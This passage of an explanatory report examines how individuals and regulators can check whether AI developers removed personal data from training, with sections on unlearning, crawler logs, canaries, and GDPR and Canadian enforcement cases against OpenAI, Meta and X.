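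Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for hidden knowledge differently. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked about the others, which nobody could have guessed from the retrained facts. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information had remained in its parameters. Newer methods may do better, and both studies concern large sets of facts or documents, not one person's post. The EDPB says unlearning may become an alternative to output filters or retraining if an algorithm can guarantee that it deletes specific data.

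The developer can add an output filter within hours, but like the opt-out list, it can confuse people who have the same name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

If the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, Tan can probably get no more than a filter now and exclusion from the next training run. Unlearning could add some protection, because users can't compress or retrain the model unless the developer lets them. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone who downloaded them before her request still has the old model, and compressing a later, unlearned version may make the information recoverable again.

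### What outsiders can check

Website operators can check whether crawlers obey their blocks by reading server logs, which record the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page and the name the visitor gave. The forum's operator can look for requests from GPTBot to pages that the forum's robots.txt file disallows, then rule out impostors by comparing the network addresses with those OpenAI publishes for its crawler. Scrapers that pose as ordinary visitors are harder to detect. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that site operators can't distinguish many scrapers from people.

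Logs also don't show what happens to a page after a bot fetches it. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) observes that studies of crawler behaviour measure whether bots fetch pages or have permission to, not what a fetch leads to. An operator who finds no forbidden requests still can't tell whether a developer got the forum's posts from Common Crawl or from someone else's copy.

Canaries, which are random numbers planted on web pages, can provide evidence that a developer trained on those pages. The forum could put one number on a page that AI crawlers may fetch and another on a page that they may not, and later ask the developer how highly the model ranks each. A high rank for the number on the blocked page would suggest that the developer had trained on that page or a copy. If only the number on the permitted page ranked high, the block probably worked, particularly if the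 forum had planted several pairs. If neither ranked high, the test would be inconclusive. Web search must be off during the test, or the chatbot may open the page, as Perplexity appears to have done in Cloudflare's test.

A regulator could check an opt-out list in a similar way. It could create web pages about invented people, some with common names, add half of those people to the list and then search the developer's training dataset for all of them. It could compare how many pages remained for each half to measure how often the list works, and check for pages about real people with the same names to estimate how many harmless pages the list removes. This test requires access to the dataset, which Tan doesn't have.

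Tan has no reliable way to confirm that a developer has removed her from a trained model. If the chatbot declines to discuss her, a filter may be the reason, and membership inference is too weak to settle the matter for one post. An auditor with the parameters could compress the model or retrain it on related facts, as the 2024 studies did, but failing to recover her post would prove little. The developer could give better evidence about its method by planting posts by invented people before training, unlearning some of them, and letting the auditor try to recover them. If the auditor succeeded, Tan would have good reason to doubt that the same method had removed her. If the auditor failed, she would have some reason for confidence, though the method might still have worked worse on her post than on the invented ones.

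## What regulators and courts have checked in real cases

If Clara Tan doubts that a developer has removed her post, she can complain to a regulator, which can get information that she can't. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand any information it needs, enter a company's premises and access its equipment. The regulators in the UK, South Korea, Japan and Singapore can also demand documents and inspect premises. So far, though, the published cases rest mostly on what developers told the authorities.

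### Italy's fine and the Rome judgment

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and ten days later temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions, including that OpenAI stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and choose consent or legitimate interest instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interest.

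The Garante then asked only whether OpenAI had identified any legal basis for training before it started. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI supplied an impact assessment whose first draft dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. It also supplied an undated legitimate interest assessment, but only when the Garante expressly asked for it. OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it until people in the EU began using ChatGPT as a service, and that it had started work on the assessment in January 2023.

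The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for this and other breaches, including its failure to report the March fault to the regulator. A missing date was enough to support the charge about training, so the Garante did not need to decide whether OpenAI's interest outweighed anyone's rights or check OpenAI's claims about its data. Some of those claims deserved a check. For example, OpenAI said that because it removed duplicates, its model learned only from information that appeared several times on the web. But removing duplicates normally leaves one copy of every document, including those that appeared only once. Searching the dataset for a few pages from small websites, such as the cycling club's, would have tested the claim.

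The Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, after OpenAI challenged the fine and the order to run a public information campaign (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, which concerned jurisdiction (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026)). Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended earlier. The court answered that only a final decision settles jurisdiction, so the Garante should have sent the file to Ireland.

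PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that other European authorities with open investigations had already done so. The allegations about training remain undecided, and the Irish regulator would now have to take them up. The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

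### Meta's users in Cologne

A German court applied the three-part test to AI training, but the company already held the data. In May 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, which Meta planned to start doing on 27 May. The court refused on 23 May.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no less intrusive means that would work as well. When it balanced that interest against users' rights, it counted in Meta's favor that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta had announced its plan, and that users could object or make their posts private. Meta said that the data would not contain identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court also noted that the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, had not acted against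 the plan.

The court also drew on the search-engine ruling that the EDPB later used in its draft scraping guidelines. It held that if a post contains sensitive data about someone other than its author, the prohibition on processing that data takes effect only once that person asks for its removal. This rule is more lenient to developers than the EDPB's draft, which requires them to take precautions from the start. It would give the club member little protection if a friend had posted the news of her heart surgery.

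The consumer association had brought urgent proceedings, in which German courts accept facts that a party makes plausible, for instance by a sworn statement. Training had not begun, so the court had to judge safeguards that Meta promised. The ruling is also of limited use to companies that crawl the web, because they have no user accounts through which to announce their plans or take objections.

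### Ireland and Grok

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for Meta, OpenAI and X, so its practice matters more than that of any other EU authority. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of European users' posts to train the chatbot Grok. TechRadar's *Grok AI is under investigation in the EU over potential GDPR violations* (2025) reports that the DPC ended the proceedings that September, when X agreed to permanently limit its use of EU users' data. The court therefore never ruled on the legal basis for the training.

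The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry on 11 April 2025 into whether public posts by people in the EU were processed lawfully and transparently to train the Grok models. As in the Cologne case, the posts come from the platform's own users. By early December 2026, the DPC had not announced a decision or published the evidence it is examining.

The DPC has moved faster by making requests. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had collected about other people. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reports that X confirmed it had suspended this use. On 4 December the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) disclosed talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and related training. Before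 Meta started training in 2025, the DPC also asked it for a report on how well its safeguards worked.

Such supervision can change a company's plans before it trains a model, when changes cost least, but it leaves outsiders little to examine. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the DPC's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, with chapters on legal basis, documentation and the right to object, but Tan can't tell from lessons drawn from many companies whether one company's filter works.

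### Canada's findings on OpenAI

The most detailed public examination of scraped training data comes from Canada, which is outside the five jurisdictions. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 6 May 2026. Canadian law generally requires consent, but the regulators also asked whether the collection was necessary and proportionate, which is close to the European test.

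The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence. OpenAI's lawyers submitted long written answers, including results of the company's internal tests. Investigators interviewed employees. They also tested ChatGPT in their own laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, checking, for example, its warnings about accuracy and whom it treated as a public figure. They do not list a search for memorized training text among their tests.

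The regulators asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. As a result, the regulators could not directly assess whether its safeguards worked. They still found against the company, largely on its own admissions. OpenAI had confirmed that it did not exclude social media, sites aimed at children or sites that might hold sensitive information about other vulnerable groups. The regulators concluded that the data "necessarily" included medical information, political beliefs and information about children, and that the collection was too broad.

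Their reasoning on less intrusive means would also be relevant to European regulators. OpenAI said that highly capable models could not be developed by such means. During the investigation, it also reported a new tool that masks private individuals' details before training. The regulators treated the tool as proof that OpenAI could have trained its older models less intrusively at a similar cost. The tool does not quite prove this, because it was built years later and may depend on techniques that were not available when those models were trained. The argument is much stronger for new models, because a developer that has such a tool can hardly claim that training without it is necessary.

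The evidence for the filter came from OpenAI. After the company adjusted the tool on a small part of a public benchmark, the tool found 98–99% of the personal data in that benchmark, with a false positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI also tested it on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts, but neither test used a web crawl. The federal commissioner still accepted that the tool, together with other measures, could significantly reduce the risk, and declared the complaint "conditionally resolved". The commissioner closed much of the case based on safeguards that the investigators had not been allowed to inspect. OpenAI must send quarterly reports with supporting evidence until it has met its further commitments, most of which concern notices, access and retention.

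The four regulators had the same evidence but reached different results. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for scraped data and could not do so. Quebec left the questions of consent and retention unresolved. The federal commissioner reasoned that people know more about AI, and are more likely to expect such training, than in 2022. By this reasoning, a company that trains first can benefit from the publicity that follows.

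### Inspections in South Korea

In March 2024 the PIPC reported on preliminary inspections of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn. Such inspections let the PIPC look for weaknesses and recommend changes without first proving a breach. It concluded that scraped training data could include Koreans' resident registration numbers and credit card numbers, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not do enough to remove them before training. It recommended stronger measures and imposed no fine for the scraping.

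The PIPC also offered developers the addresses of web pages where a government agency had found exposed personal data, so that they could leave those pages out. A regulator with such a list could later check independently whether developers had left them out, by asking for a search of a training dataset and counting how many of the listed pages were still there.

The PIPC's 2025 inspection of the Chinese company DeepSeek mainly concerned users' data. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent this data abroad without proper consent and had given users no way to keep their prompts out of training. DeepSeek agreed to make changes.

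### How strong the evidence was

The table ranks evidence by how much it can reveal about a model's training data. It leaves out the Grok inquiry, whose evidence is not public.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can show | Published cases that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | What the company is prepared to stand by | Italy, Cologne, Canada, South Korea |
| Documents | What the company decided, and when | Italy (two assessments), Canada (internal test results) |
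| Queries to the model | That the model reveals a particular fact | Canada, but not to look for memorized text |
| Sample of the dataset | How much personal data the filters missed | None reported |
| Training logs | Which data went into which model | None reported |

Which evidence is strongest depends on the question. In Italy, the question was when the company had made its assessment, and documents were the best evidence because only a dated record shows that. If a model answers a single query with someone's unlisted phone number, that answer can be stronger evidence than many documents, but failing to extract personal data this way proves little. Training logs are strong evidence only if the developer could not have rewritten them afterwards.

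Data subjects get less information than regulators do. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it gives people access to training data only if it can verify that the data relates uniquely to them. If Tan had a common name and the post did not include her email address or phone number, she would learn only whether the words "Clara Tan" appear in the datasets.

In 2024, respondents to an ICO consultation suggested many technical safeguards but, apart from theory and proofs of concept, did not supply enough "verifiable evidence" for the ICO to assess how well they worked. Better evidence has appeared since, mostly about datasets, filters and models that anyone can download. Researchers have audited the images in CommonPool, measured the errors of published filters and tested Google's VaultGemma for memorization. For the main commercial models, the Canadian case suggests that regulators still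 rely on the developer's own figures. Ten developers promised the ICO in October 2026 that they would assess safeguards more rigorously, but this would help outsiders only if they published the results.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO new powers to require a report from an approved expert and to summon people for interview. Such an expert could audit a filtered dataset confidentially.

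### Tools that could make checking easier

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market at that time have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. Under the Commission's template, companies list the large public datasets they used, the names of their crivlers and the dates when they collected data. They also list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

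Suppose a crawler collected pages from 20 million domains. The summary would list two million, which might include a patients' forum with thousands of posts but probably not a cycling club with 30 pages. If the developer had taken the pages from Common Crawl, it would only need to name Common Crawl. The summary could help Tan decide which company to write to, but it can't show whether her post survived the filters, and it is the developer's own statement.

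France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is developing tests of finished AI models through PANAME, a project it launched in June 2025 with the national cybersecurity agency, a government unit that studies digital platforms and a research programme led by the computing institute Inria. The partners planned to spend 18 months building a software library, at least partly open source, that tests whether people can get personal data out of a model. A regulator could then run the same attacks on two companies' models and compare the results, which would be a real improvement on accepting each company's choice of test. The tests would not show which pages a model was trained on, and a good score would mean only that the model had resisted the attacks in the library.

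Proof-of-training-data methods are meant to show that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in 2023. In outline, the developer first deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. During training, it records the order in which it uses the data and saves copies of the model at intervals. A checker then repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals and compares the results with the developer's.

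The checker can repeat a random sample of the training instead of all of it. Suppose the developer divided training into 10,000 intervals and falsified 5% of them. If the checker repeated 60 at random, it would have about a 5% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of missing every false one, and would use about 0.6% of the original computing. But it would very probably miss a few extra pages added to a single interval. Computer chips also produce slightly different results each time, so the checker has to allow small differences, which could hide small additions.

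This method would fill the gap that a dataset audit leaves, but it can't show that the scraping was lawful. It also works only if the developer keeps the records from the start, so it comes too late for models already in use. Nobody has demonstrated it on any of the largest commercial models.

### What follows if a developer fails the test

According to the EDPB, an EU authority that finds training unlawful can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, so the authority weighs the gravity of the breach and the risk to people against technical and financial feasibility. It may also consider whether retraining would correct the problem.

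None of the cases above ended with an order to delete a model, but in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. For large language models, such an order may come too late to matter. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, more than a year before the Canadian findings. Datasets stay in use longer than models. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had kept its unstructured web data for as long as it needed to train successive models, so an order to clean the dataset would affect future models.

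The EDPB's 2024 Opinion distinguishes three situations in which someone goes on using a model after unlawful training.

If the developer uses a model that retains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run its chatbot, the breach counts against it in the balancing test, because people whose data it took unlawfully have more at risk and less reason to expect the use. An order to delete the data would also prevent the developer from using it later. National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law.

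A company that uses another developer's model, such as a bank that buys or downloads one, has to make its own use lawful. It should also carry out an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check should be. Since the Rome judgment, a bank looking for a European ruling against OpenAI over training would find an annulled fine and no decision on the merits. The Canadian report applies a different law. Until a lead authority decides a case, companies have little to rely on except developers' assurances.

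**If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it**, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect its use. The authority can still punish the unlawful training. If the bank later feeds customers' data into the model, the GDPR applies to that data, but the developer's breach does not make the bank's processing unlawful. To test a claim of anonymity, an authority would need kinds of evidence that no published case has yet used.
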